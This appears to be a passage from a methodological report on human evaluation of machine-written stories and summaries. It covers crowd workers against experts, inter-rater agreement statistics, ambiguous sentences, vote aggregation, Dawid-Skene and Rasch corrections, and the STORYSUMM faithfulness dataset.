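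Three Mechanical Turk workers scored each story from 1 to 5, and so did three teachers, each with a degree or certificate in teaching English as a second language. The researchers collected crowd ratings of the human-written stories on three days, with different workers each day, so the first row of the table shows ranges.

| Raters | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance to prompt, human | Relevance to prompt, GPT-2 |
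|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers who saw one kind of story | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd workers who saw both side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

Crowd workers who saw only one kind of story scored GPT-2's stories almost as high as human ones. On the third day, human stories averaged 3.46 for relevance and GPT-2's averaged 3.44. The teachers clearly preferred the human stories on both qualities.

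The teachers did this even though they hardly agreed about individual stories. Their alpha for coherence was 0.14 on the human stories and 0.17 on GPT-2's. For GPT-2's stories, it was slightly negative for likability and reached its highest value, 0.54, for relevance. A researcher who kept only raters with an alpha above 0.67 would have dismissed the group that could tell human stories from GPT-2's. Averaging over 200 stories removed much of the noise, as it did for summarizers. Alpha also understates the teachers' agreement about the human stories, because most of those stories were coherent and got similar scores. All three teachers agreed on the coherence score for 25% of the human stories and 13% of GPT-2's.

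Expertise explains only part of the contrast. The teachers rated the human stories first and GPT-2's a week later, so they could compare GPT-2's with the human ones. The workers in the first row couldn't make that comparison. When the workers in the second row saw both kinds of story, most of the workers' apparent inability to see the difference disappeared. They rated GPT-2's stories 0.79 points lower than the human ones on relevance, compared with 1.28 points lower for the teachers.

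*Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) describes a follow-up in which three other teachers rated human and GPT-2 stories in random order. They also preferred the human stories, though less clearly on grammar. Because these teachers also saw both kinds, we don't know whether teachers would have scored the GPT-2 stories so low if they had seen only those.

Some of the workers were barely reading. On average, about 42% of the crowd ratings came from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds per story. Mechanical Turk recorded an average of 360 seconds for one worker, but the median time calculated from the gaps between submissions was 13 seconds. Nobody can judge a story that quickly, so this worker's scores are little evidence of how well non-experts judge stories. Good teachers did not cost much more, at $187.50 for 200 stories compared with $144 for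 the crowd.

### Easy to read, with little in it

Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, studied summaries from the 2009 Text Analysis Conference. Each system had to condense ten news articles on a topic into 100 words, and the conference's eight expert judges scored the results from 1 to 10. Gillick and Liu paid Mechanical Turk workers to rescore eight of the systems on 44 topics, with two workers per summary. One of the eight was a baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article. Its summaries read smoothly but ignored the other nine articles.

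Both groups gave the baseline the highest score for linguistic quality. For overall quality, the experts ranked it sixth and the crowd workers ranked it first. Gillick and Liu suggest that readability matters more to amateurs than to experts, or is easier for amateurs to identify.

They conclude that crowd workers are unlikely to reproduce the experts' ranking, but their published averages are more encouraging. Without the baseline, the workers ranked the other seven systems in the same order as the experts, except that they swapped two adjacent systems whose scores differed by 0.04. A random ranking of seven systems would match the experts' this closely only about once in 720 tries. The workers' averages differed from the experts' mainly on one system, whose summaries read well but left out content. Summaries by current language models also read well, so this is a worrying flaw for raters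 to miss.

The task may have contributed, since the workers saw two reference summaries instead of the source articles. Gillick and Liu note that nobody had studied how this shortcut biases ratings.

Individual scores were much noisier than the averages. Two workers' overall scores for the same summary differed by 2.4 points on average. Differences between raters explained 44% of the variation in the workers' scores, and differences between systems explained 5%. For the experts, the figures were 28% and 13%. The experts were not very consistent either. When two summaries were identical, the same expert gave them the same overall score only 53% of the time, although the scores were rarely more than a point apart.

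### Selecting workers who agree

Gillick and Liu warned their workers that they would reject scores that deviated from other workers' average. They wanted to encourage care, but the warning also gave workers a reason to ignore any unusual flaws they noticed.

Filtering workers by agreement can do similar damage. Suppose ten workers judge a smooth summary that leaves out most of the story. Six think it is fine, and four notice what is missing. Each of the six agrees with five of the other nine workers, while each of the four agrees with only three. A rule that keeps workers who agree with at least half of the others would remove all four who were right and leave six who agree perfectly with each other.

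In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang and colleagues used a better filter to find their 12 high-agreement workers. They gave 200 workers three summaries, each with six yes-or-no questions, and compared the answers with their own. Sixty-two workers failed an attention check, and 26 passed with at most one mistake. Twelve of these finished a longer task, and their high agreement was a result of this process rather than a requirement for entering it.

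Even so, matching the researchers' answers on a few questions is limited evidence that a worker will be accurate on others. In the next task, workers compared two summaries and scored, from 1 to 5, how much of the information in one also appeared in the other. The eight selected workers who finished it agreed with an alpha of 0.53, compared with 0.08 for workers who had not gone through the selection.

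The researchers also tried selecting workers with MACE, a statistical method that estimates each worker's competence from the workers' answers. As they raised the competence cutoff, alpha rose from 0.38 to 0.75. At the highest cutoff, however, only 18 of the 30 batches had any workers left, with an average of 1.2 workers per batch, so the 0.75 is based on very little overlap between workers.

None of these selection methods produced clear agreement with experts. On 50 randomly chosen questions, the selected workers' median scores had a rank correlation of 0.03 with the experts'. The correlation was 0.10 for the MACE workers and 0.08 for a third group, recruited through CloudResearch. The 95% confidence interval for the selected workers ran from −0.61 to 0.65, which the researchers consider too wide to support a conclusion. Fifty independent questions would normally give a narrower interval,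 about −0.25 to 0.31, so the evidence may be somewhat stronger than the researchers suggest.

The selected workers did agree significantly with the CloudResearch workers, whom the researchers had recruited separately. Two groups of crowd workers can therefore agree with each other without either clearly agreeing with the experts.

The groups gave very different scores on one of the 50 questions. The reference summary said that a chief executive who avoids the press is rare. The other summary said, "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight." Asked how much of the second summary's information was also in the first, the experts gave a median score of 1, meaning almost none. The selected workers gave a 5, meaning all of it, and the other two groups gave a 4 and a 5. It is hard to read the two texts in any way that would justify a 4 or a 5.

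Still, the experts agreed with each other only about as well as the selected workers did, with an alpha of 0.52.

### When non-experts do well

Non-experts can do well when they have been screened for the task. For example, the freelancers Krishna and colleagues hired did far better on the qualification test than experienced Mechanical Turk workers. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2009 study by Callison-Burch on machine translation, where non-experts' judgments can match experts'.

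*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites work that found crowd workers suitable for judging most aspects of quality, but not repetition or usefulness. Other work it cites found that crowd workers tend to judge a text by its form instead of its content, which fits the high score for the copied news openings. The survey also reports that agreement between linguists and crowd workers can be extremely low.

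Paying crowd workers more doesn't guarantee better work. Gillick and Liu had to reject more of the work when they paid 10 cents per task than when they paid 7, and they suspect that the higher rate attracted people who cared more about the money. Both rates were so low that the result is weak evidence of what a properly paid non-expert could do.

### Who the experts are

The word "expert" covers people with quite different skills in these studies.

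| Study | Experts | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Fabbri and colleagues | Three people who had written about summarization | Five per summary |
| Gillick and Liu | Eight judges at the Text Analysis Conference, one per topic | Two per summary |
| Karpinska and colleagues | Three English teachers | Three per story |
| Zhang and colleagues, qualification test | The paper's authors | 200 candidates |
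| Zhang and colleagues, longer task | Three outside researchers | 12 selected workers |

None of these studies chose experts for their knowledge of the texts' subjects. A summarization researcher knows what "consistency" means on a rating form, but may know no more about Chinese business than a crowd worker does. When such experts disagree with a crowd about a summary of a business article, their main advantage is that they understand the rating criteria.

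The risk of bias is greater when authors act as the experts. They know what they meant by each term, so they mark a worker wrong for reading an ambiguous instruction in another reasonable way. The qualification test in *A Needle in a Haystack* selected workers partly for interpreting the terms as its authors did. The English teachers had no such link to the definitions, which may help explain why they agreed so little.

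### Workers who ask a language model

Three of these studies predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Workers in those studies who wanted to save effort had to guess, but a worker can now paste the article and the question into a chatbot and submit its answer.

Copying answers from the same model would raise agreement whether or not the labels improved, so a researcher who sees only the agreement can't tell whether they did. Suppose three workers answer yes-or-no questions independently and are each right 70% of the time. Any two of them agree on 58% of the questions, and a majority vote is right on 78%. Now suppose two of them copy the same model, which always answers a given question the same way. If the model is right 85% of the time, average agreement between pairs of workers rises to 76%. If it is right only 60% of the time, agreement still rises, to 69%. The two copied answers always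 form a majority, so the labels are as accurate as the model, which is better than the independent workers' 78% in the first case and worse in the second.

Copying might even bring workers closer to experts. On the 50 questions that Zhang and colleagues used, GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.83 with the experts' (confidence interval 0.41 to 0.96). A worker who secretly copied GPT-4 would probably have matched the experts better than the carefully selected workers did. But three such workers would supply only one independent opinion, and GPT-4 would score almost perfectly if researchers tested it against the workers' labels.

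Speed is a poor test of whether workers are copying from a chatbot, since someone who answers in 13 seconds may just be clicking at random. Researchers could include questions with known answers that popular models tend to get wrong. Workers who repeatedly gave the same wrong answers as the models would probably be copying, although people and models can also make the same mistake independently.

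## When raters disagree, is one of them mistaken?

A news article reports that after Donald Trump refused to recommit to the Paris climate deal, Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, said Europe could no longer completely depend on others. A summary says that she spoke "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit." This fits the article if it means that she spoke after Brexit and after Trump's comments on climate change. If it means that Trump commented on both subjects, the article doesn't support it.

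*Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses this sentence as an example of a text that supports two readings. Two careful raters could give it opposite labels without either being wrong.

They could also disagree for more ordinary reasons. One of them may have skipped the line about the Paris deal and concluded that Trump never mentioned the climate. Rereading the article should fix that oversight. Or both may have read everything properly but applied different rules for whether "comments on climate change" fairly describes refusing to recommit to a climate deal. If the instructions don't say how loose a paraphrase may be, each rater has to choose a rule.

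Real instructions leave gaps like this. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reprint the instructions OpenAI gave the raters who scored its news summaries. Raters had to judge whether a summary matched the "post" and its purpose, such as asking for advice, although they were reading news articles. On accuracy, a summary that includes anything not in the source can get at most 5 out of 7, and a 7 requires no incorrect statements or misleading implications. The instructions don't describe a 6, so a rater who finds a slightly misleading implication but no unsupported statement has to guess the score.

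Clearer instructions don't remove all disagreement. In a pilot study described in *Agreement is overrated*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) wrote guidelines for judging computer-generated questions and revised them through several rounds of discussion and test ratings, but some disagreement remained.

When two raters give a sentence opposite labels, the labels don't show why they disagree. One way to find out is to ask both raters to say in their own words what the sentence means. If their paraphrases differ and the grammar allows both, the sentence is ambiguous. If the paraphrases match, the raters disagree about the facts in the source or about the labeling rule.

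### Adding "ambiguous" as a label

Koupaee and colleagues call a summary ambiguous if the source allows several correct interpretations of it that lead to opposite verdicts on whether it is faithful. They list 16 types of ambiguity, most of which fall into three groups. The first covers inferences that the source never states, such as "Some streets will be closed on February 2-3" in a summary of an article about a two-day street festival. The second covers meaning, such as describing a converted trawler as a fishing boat. The third covers lost or merged context, such as presenting an expert's hypothetical scenario about a cyberattack as a warning.

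Professional linguists applied the list to 770 sentences from meeting summaries, with two linguists per sentence. The final labels mark 131 sentences (17%) as ambiguous. The most common types were common-sense inferences (30), deductions (29) and conflations, which merge separate facts (28). Only five sentences had two possible grammatical structures, like the one about Merkel. The counts for all types add up to 155, presumably because some sentences have more than one type.

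The linguists often disagreed about which sentences were ambiguous, with a kappa of about 0.40. Two experts then reviewed both linguists' answers and made the final decision, and kappa rose to about 0.73. Koupaee and colleagues say this shows how important the expert review was. But the experts had seen the linguists' answers, so the 0.73 doesn't measure independent agreement. The extra label let raters record that a sentence has two readings, but they often disagreed about when to use it.

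The category is also broader than its definition. The linguists were told to judge how hard a sentence was to check against the source, and a sentence can be hard to check without having two correct readings. In one example from the annotation guide, a city council increases funding for libraries and postpones a separate proposal to extend park opening hours. The summary says that the council approved longer library hours. The guide classes this as ambiguous because it mixes up two topics, but the sentence is false on any reading, so a rater who follows the guide could excuse a plain error.

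When the researchers removed the ambiguous sentences, language models' verdicts agreed better with the human labels in every setup. They didn't test whether human raters also agreed better with each other. Removing hard cases of any kind would probably improve agreement, so a fairer test would compare this result with the effect of removing 131 sentences that were hard for some other reason.

The researchers also tried to detect ambiguous sentences automatically with Meta's Llama 3, scoring each method so that guessing would get 50%. They first asked the model the same question 41 times and called a sentence ambiguous if the verdicts were almost evenly split. This method scored 52%. They then had four copies of the model debate each summary, with two told to start from the view that it was faithful and two from the view that it wasn't. Calling a sentence ambiguous if no copy had changed its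 verdict after three rounds scored 66%. Having the model read the arguments and judge whether both sides had a sound one scored 71%. The reasons were more useful for detecting ambiguity than the split in the verdicts, and the same may be true of human raters.

### The case for keeping the disagreement

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that researchers should stop treating differences between raters' labels as noise. She prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both be right. People mostly agree on whether a picture contains a bird, but they can reasonably differ on whether a comment is toxic. Keeping only one label per item discards these differences. Plank distinguishes variation from errors, such as slips of attention, but says researchers have largely neglected how to tell them apart.

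Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether such differences are random errors. They showed almost 500 pairs of short sentences to crowd workers, aiming for 50 workers per pair. Each worker used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. If the differences were random errors, the ratings for a pair should cluster around one answer. If the workers held two different views, the ratings should form two clusters, and new workers' ratings should fall into the same two.

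The researchers fitted both patterns, a single cluster and multiple clusters, to most of the ratings and checked them against ten ratings per pair they had held back. Most pairs had a single cluster, but in 20% of pairs a second cluster accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. In general, the extra clusters also predicted the held-back ratings. In one case, workers disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

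Adding context didn't reduce disagreement. In a smaller experiment, the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 when workers compared single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 when they read a whole paragraph first. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski acknowledge that longer texts take more effort, which could make ratings more erratic.

Their main result is good evidence that the disagreements are not random slips, but weaker evidence that the texts support two readings. They kept the instructions light because they wanted natural judgments, so some of the second clusters may come from workers who understood the question differently. A common misreading would also produce a second cluster that would reappear with new workers.

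Amidei and colleagues argue that low agreement doesn't make ratings of computer-written text worthless, because people differ legitimately in how they interpret and judge language. They surveyed 135 papers with human evaluations, published from 2008 to 2018, and found that only 24 reported how much the raters agreed. Most of the reported values were too low by the stricter convention from content analysis. They had already questioned whether higher agreement makes an evaluation more valuable in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (2018).

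One recommendation is to report correlation alongside agreement. If one judge gives three texts scores of 2, 3 and 4 and a stricter judge gives them 1, 2 and 3, they never agree on a score, but they put the texts in the same order and their scores correlate perfectly. Correlation helps much less with yes-or-no verdicts on critiques, because it equals kappa, a measure of agreement, when both raters say yes equally often.

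These are good reasons to publish every rater's label, as Plank recommends, but they don't settle what to do about a particular critique. An editor still has to decide whether to change the sentence about Merkel, and a developer who trains a model on the critique has to decide whether to reward it. The fact that readers differ doesn't establish whether the article reports a comment by Trump on Brexit.

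Rewording the critique can sometimes resolve the dispute. "The summary falsely says that Trump commented on Brexit" is valid on only one reading. "A reader could take this to mean that Trump commented on Brexit, which the article doesn't report" is true on either reading, and the ambiguity is a flaw that a writer can fix. Rewording doesn't work for the King Steve critique, because raters disagree about what the summary should contain, not what it means.

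### Combining the votes

When a verdict is necessary, the rule for combining votes matters a great deal. Suppose three raters each catch 60% of flawed sentences and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones, and that they make their mistakes independently, which real raters often don't.

Under majority rule, the group catches a flaw if at least two of the three raters flag it, which happens for 64.8% of flaws (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). It also wrongly flags 0.7% of sound sentences. If a single flag is enough, the group misses a flaw only when all three raters miss it, so it catches 93.6% of flaws (1 − 0.4³) but wrongly flags 14.3% of sound sentences.

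The table applies these rates to 1,000 sentences, 100 of which are flawed. In the last row, an adjudicator who is right 90% of the time decides every case where the raters disagree.

| Rule | Flaws caught, out of 100 | Sound sentences flagged, out of 900 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater alone | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| Majority of three | 65 | 7 | 91% |
| Any single flag | 94 | 128 | 42% |
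| All three must flag | 22 | 0 | 99% |
| Adjudicator settles splits | 86 | 13 | 87% |

Requiring two of three raters to agree catches hardly more flaws than using one rater. It helps mainly by removing most of the wrong flags. Counting a flaw as real when any rater flags it makes sense if someone will check the flags afterwards, or if a missed flaw could do serious harm, as in a medical summary. This rule is bad for automatically marking summaries down, because more than half of its flags are wrong.

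Whether to trust a flag from only one rater depends on how common flaws are. In this example, where 10% of sentences are flawed, only 19% of such flags are right. If 40% of sentences were flawed, 59% of them would be right. Goyal and colleagues kept every worker's marks, which suited long summaries from older models with plenty of errors but could work badly on a summary that is almost clean.

Adjudication looks like the best compromise in the table, but the adjudicator has to read 200 of the 1,000 sentences and never sees the six flaws that all three raters missed. The 90% figure may also be optimistic, since the sentences the raters disagree on are likely to be the hard ones.

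Some researchers instead drop any item on which raters disagree. In the example, this would discard 72 of the 100 flawed sentences. The raters would agree on all of the remaining 28, but six would be wrongly labeled "sound". Plank cites evidence that training only on high-agreement items can also make models worse.

A soft label records how raters split instead of picking one answer, so the King Steve critique would get 0.67. Researchers can train a model to predict the split, or score it on how closely its predictions match the split. Plank complains that most papers proposing such training methods still test them against single labels.

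But the share of raters who flag a text is not the probability that it is flawed. In the example above, a sentence flagged by two of three raters has an 87% chance of being flawed, and one flagged by a single rater has a 19% chance. Three votes are also weak evidence of what readers in general think. If the public were evenly divided about a critique, three randomly chosen raters would still be unanimous 25% of the time.

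### Estimating each rater's mistakes

These rules give every rater the same weight, although some raters are more careful than others. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating the true labels and each rater's error rates together, without an answer key. For sentences that are either flawed or sound, it works like this:

1. Start with a provisional probability that each sentence is flawed, such as its share of flags.
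2. Treat these probabilities as if they were correct, and use them to estimate the overall share of flawed sentences and two rates for each rater, one for catching flaws and one for wrongly flagging sound sentences.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each sentence is flawed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For step 2, suppose a rater flagged two sentences with provisional probabilities of being flawed of 0.9 and 0.7, and cleared two with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. The four probabilities add up to 2.0, which is the expected number of flawed sentences. The flagged sentences account for 1.6 of that, so the rater's estimated catch rate is 1.6 / 2.0, or 80%. The same calculation using the probabilities of being sound gives an estimated wrong-flag rate of 0.4 / 2.0, or 20%.

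Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{votes}) = \frac{\pi F}{\pi F + (1-\pi) S}$$

Here $\pi$ is the estimated share of flawed sentences, $F$ is the probability of these votes if the sentence is flawed, and $S$ is their probability if it is sound.

Suppose 10% of sentences are flawed and three raters judge them independently. Raters A and B are careless, catching 30% of flaws and flagging 20% of sound sentences. Rater C catches 90% of flaws and flags only 2% of sound sentences. The probability that C alone flags a sentence is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.441 if it is flawed and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.0128 if it is sound. A sentence that only C flags therefore has a 79% chance of being flawed. If A and B flag a sentence and C clears it, the chance is under 3%. In both cases, a majority vote would usually be wrong.

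The method's only evidence that C is careful is how C's votes relate to everyone else's. A rater who usually agrees with the emerging consensus gets low estimated error rates, and then has more influence on that consensus. This works well if the initial consensus is mostly right, but otherwise the method can give the most weight to the raters who are most consistently wrong.

### What 75% agreement says about accuracy

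The simplest version of the problem has two raters who answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right with probability $p$, and they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their raw agreement is

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Suppose two raters answer yes-or-no questions, are equally accurate, and make errors independently. If they agree 75% of the time, as labelers and researchers roughly did in OpenAI's 2022 study of critiques, each is right either about 85% of the time or about 15% of the time. The votes alone aren't enough to tell which, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two raters who are usually wrong can agree as often as two who are usually right.

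A third rater helps to show who is more accurate, but doesn't remove the ambiguity. For two raters with different accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$,

$$2A - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Solving the three equations together gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, or else 10%, 20% and 30%. Dawid and Skene's method has the same ambiguity, because the model would fit the votes exactly as well if "flawed" and "sound" were swapped throughout and the error rates changed to match. Starting from the vote shares usually leads to the solution in which most raters are right, but that is an assumption the votes don't confirm.

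It is usually safe to assume that raters are right more often than wrong, because few people are wrong 85% of the time on simple questions unless they have misunderstood the scale or the task. Ten sentences with known answers are also enough to check this, since a rater who is right 85% of the time should get eight or nine right, and one who is right 15% of the time should get one or two.

The 85% figure also assumes that the two raters are equally accurate. They would still agree 75% of the time if one were always right and the other were right 75% of the time. The formula also assumes that each rater is as accurate on flawed sentences as on sound ones. Two of the raters from the voting example, who miss 40% of flaws, agree on 87% of sentences when 10% are flawed. From that agreement, the formula gives an accuracy of 93%, which is close to their true overall accuracy of 91.5% but doesn't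 show how many flaws they miss.

The formula assumes that every question has one right answer. Suppose two perfectly careful raters always agree on half of the sentences, but the other half support two readings and each rater picks one at random. They will agree on about 75% of the sentences. The formula then gives each rater an error rate of about 15%, even though neither has made a mistake.

*Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) examines disagreement between whole studies, in three cases where two teams repeated the same human evaluation and got contradictory results. In one case, the original study and one repeat ranked a template-based system last at summarizing basketball games, while the other repeat ranked it first. In all three cases, the judgements of groups of language models clearly agreed with the original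 study and one of the repeats. Huidrom and Belz conclude that the other repeat is probably wrong, because otherwise all the other results would have to be wrong.

That is a reasonable bet, but it again assumes the majority is right. The models would add little if they shared the mistakes of the human raters they agreed with. In one of the three cases, the comparison covered only three systems, so even a correlation near 1 could easily arise by chance.

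### Correcting for harsh raters

Scores on a scale need a different model, because a rater can be harsh without misunderstanding anything. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used the many-facet Rasch model to correct the OpenAI ratings. Agreement had been low before the correction, with quadratic weighted kappa ranging from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy on the 371 summaries with at least two raters. This was partly because most raters gave so many 7s.

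The model predicts how likely a rater is to give one score instead of the score just below it:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \rho - \tau_k$$

In this equation, $P_k$ is the probability of score $k$, $\theta$ is the quality of the summary, $\delta$ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, $\rho$ is the rater's severity, and $\tau_k$ is the rater's own threshold for giving score $k$. The thresholds allow for raters who avoid the ends of the scale. Suppose the other terms add up to 1 for a rater of average severity ($\rho$ = 0) who is choosing between a 5 and a 6. The odds of a 6 are then about 2.7 to 1, compared with 1 to 1 for a rater with a severity of 1. A 5 from the harsher rater is therefore weaker evidence that the summary is poor.

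The model can separate harsh raters from bad summaries only if the raters' work overlaps. If one person gave low marks to 50 summaries that nobody else read, the rater could be harsh or the summaries could be bad. In the OpenAI data, most raters scored all the competing summaries of each article they worked on, which provides the overlap.

Three of the 15 raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale. Rater 10 and other severe raters had scored one of the models trained on human feedback, which helps explain why that model moved up once the researchers corrected the scores.

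Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their analysis a proof of concept, and the new ranking needs confirmation. They fitted the model separately to each summarizer's ratings because they could not estimate a version that included all the summarizers. Separate fits don't automatically put the summarizers on the same scale.

The correction also assumes that severity is a habit to subtract. The three severe raters were the ones who didn't give mostly 7s, and the researchers say the 7s could mean that the summaries were good or that the raters couldn't tell the scores apart. If Rater 10 gave low scores after noticing flaws the others missed, the model would still count this as severity and raise the scores of the summaries Rater 10 had marked down.

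## Can raters agree and still miss the flaw?

Sometimes every rater misses the same flaw, so their votes don't show it. To find such flaws, researchers need other people to judge the same texts in a different way. *STORYSUMM* reports such a comparison.

The researchers took 32 short stories from two Reddit forums for amateur fiction and had OpenAI and Anthropic models write three summaries of each. The 96 summaries average about 140 words.

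Three Upwork freelancers judged the summaries sentence by sentence and gave a reason for every error they marked. If at least two of them marked the same sentence, the whole summary counted as unfaithful. By this rule, 35 summaries were unfaithful. The raters' Fleiss' kappa was 0.85, which is good even by the stricter convention from content analysis. Many studies would have treated these labels as ground truth without checking further.

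Three of the paper's authors then judged each summary as a whole, without seeing the freelancers' labels. At first, all three agreed on only 46% of the summaries, compared with about 26% if they had labeled at random. They discussed the rest until they agreed, and judged 43 summaries unfaithful. The paper reports the faithful share as 45% in the text but 55% in the tables. The text probably gives the unfaithful share by mistake, since 43 of the 96 summaries is 45% and the other counts fit the tables.

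GPT-4 listed possible errors in each summary for three new freelancers, who wrote down why they agreed or disagreed with each suggestion before labeling the summary. They labeled 65 summaries unfaithful.

To merge the labels, the authors kept every summary that they or the unaided freelancers had flagged. They also checked the errors the assisted freelancers had accepted and threw out the ones they considered false. This left 60 unfaithful summaries.

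| Group | Fleiss' kappa | Summaries flagged | Kept in the merged labels | Found by this group alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided freelancers, by sentence | 0.85 | 35 | 35 | 2 |
| Authors, by summary | 0.27 before discussion | 43 | 43 | 4 |
| Assisted freelancers, by summary | 0.23 | 65 | 50 | 6 |

The unaided freelancers had by far the highest agreement, with a kappa of 0.85, but they missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries, more than either of the other groups. The difference in kappa comes partly from the different units, so it doesn't show that disagreement helps people find errors. But a researcher who saw only the freelancers' kappa would have had no reason to suspect that they had missed so many unfaithful summaries.

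Despite the coefficient of 0.85, the freelancers disagreed about some of the flaws they did find. In 21 of their 35 unfaithful summaries, the three never all marked the same sentence. They could also label a sentence as mere commentary, and if the coefficient includes that label, agreement on it may have raised the 0.85.

The freelancers had passed a screening exercise, but it tested only obvious errors, such as a summary mentioning a man's promotion that isn't in the story. A person who notices this can still overlook a subtler mistake.

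Most of the errors that only one group found are small. Only the unaided freelancers noticed that a summary switches between "he" and "her" for a male narrator. Only the authors objected to "a small terrier named Tomorrow", because in the story the dog just thinks that is his name after hearing "I'll see you tomorrow." Only the assisted freelancers noticed that a summary has one man both reject the protagonist and call her a Karen, when his husband is the one who insults her.

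Many readers wouldn't care who said "Karen", but other missed errors concern the plot. In one story, a man invites a woman to dinner on Valentine's Day so that he can kill her and eat her heart. The unaided freelancers accepted a summary that introduces him as someone who "dreams of finding love". But the summary goes on to describe the murder, so it doesn't mislead the reader for long.

### Are the extra flaws real?

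The authors decided that 15 of the 65 summaries flagged by the assisted freelancers were faithful after all. In one story, the narrator, Hope, says that Margaret Scott "cursed my father, with me as the vessel". The summary calls Hope a victim of the curse. GPT-4 suggested that this was an error, and the freelancers agreed, since the curse was technically on her father. But Hope also says that Margaret cursed her "to this life", so the summary is right.

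GPT-4 had made two other false suggestions about the same summary, and the freelancers rejected both. It made false suggestions partly because its instructions required it to name a possible inconsistency and not to answer that there was none, so every suggestion it made about a faithful summary was false.

The paper describes the errors that the unaided freelancers missed as obvious once pointed out. This is weak evidence that an error is real, because the false error about Hope also convinced people once GPT-4 had pointed it out. The authors say they are sure about the 19 summaries that they flagged and the unaided freelancers cleared, because they had settled those labels among themselves. But this is also rater agreement, and the authors had initially agreed on less than half of the summaries.

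The written explanations are better evidence, because anyone can check them against the story. In one story, for example, the narrator trades a gold coin for 3 silver ones, but the summary gives the number as 15.

Other cases are harder to settle. For *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025), Subbiah, Kim and colleagues returned to the same dataset and labeled each claim as objective or subjective. Most of the claims labeled unfaithful were also labeled subjective. One summary says that aliens abducted a character, while the story mentions only strange figures. Many readers find the inference reasonable, and others correctly object that the story never says so.

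The follow-up also casts doubt on how far the 0.85 generalizes. On model-written summaries of 15 of the stories, all three raters gave the same label to only 73% of the claims. Pairs of raters therefore agreed on at most 82% of the claims on average, and since kappa can't be higher than raw agreement, it was at most 0.82. If a fifth of the labels were "unfaithful" and the rest "faithful", kappa would be about 0.43.

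The total of 60 is uncertain because it comes from 32 stories and three people per group, and the stories are amateur work that can be confusing by accident. The authors had removed stories that were too ambiguous for them to agree on, but they also served as one of the groups and judged another group's flags. Even if half of the 25 extra summaries turned out to be defensible, the unaided freelancers would still have missed about a quarter of the unfaithful ones.

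### What missing flaws do to scores

Incomplete labels also distort comparisons between people and programs. *STORYSUMM* uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unfaithful summaries a method catches and the share of faithful ones it clears. The best automatic method on the full dataset was FABLES, in which ChatGPT splits a summary into claims and GPT-4 checks each one.

| Scored against | Authors | FABLES |
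|---|---|---|
| Unaided freelancers' labels | 68.7% | 67.1% |
| Merged labels | 85.8% | 65.3% |

A developer with only the freelancers' labels could conclude that FABLES was about as good as the authors, since both caught 24 of the 35 summaries the freelancers labeled unfaithful. But 19 of the authors' other flags count as wrong under the freelancers' labels and correct under the merged labels.

The second row exaggerates the authors' lead, because the merged labels count as unfaithful every summary they flagged. They could lose points for missing an unfaithful summary but not for wrongly flagging a faithful one. The unaided freelancers had the same advantage. They and FABLES each caught 35 of the 60 unfaithful summaries, but the freelancers scored higher, at 79.2%, only because FABLES also wrongly flagged some faithful summaries.

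A smaller test avoids this problem. Four other freelancers labeled 33 of the summaries without help, and the researchers did not merge their labels. The freelancers caught 12 of the 25 unfaithful summaries and wrongly flagged none of the eight faithful ones. FABLES caught 17 and wrongly flagged three. Balanced accuracy was 74.0% for the freelancers and 65.3% for FABLES, but with only eight faithful summaries, each wrong flag lowers the score by more than six points. The test is weak evidence that people are much better than FABLES at finding unfaithful summaries.

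Four more freelancers read a critique by Claude before labeling the same 33 summaries. They caught only nine flawed summaries and wrongly flagged three, for a balanced accuracy of 49.2%, about the same as guessing. The researchers dropped this method.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and releasing them, then checking how many in a second catch carry marks. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, apply the same method to two people who search the literature for relevant papers. If A finds $N_A$ items, B finds $N_B$, and both find $N_{AB}$, the estimated total is

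$$N \approx \frac{N_A N_B}{N_{AB}}$$

*STORYSUMM* doesn't estimate the total number of unfaithful summaries, but its counts allow it. The unaided freelancers found 35 and the authors found 43, including 24 of the same ones. So the authors found 24 / 35, or about 69%, of the unfaithful summaries that the freelancers found. If they found the same share of all unfaithful summaries, the total is 43 / (24 / 35), or about 63.

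Together, the two groups found 54, so they would have missed about nine. One of Webster and Kemp's more exact formulas gives about 11, with a standard deviation of about 6. The assisted freelancers then found six more, which is consistent with these estimates.

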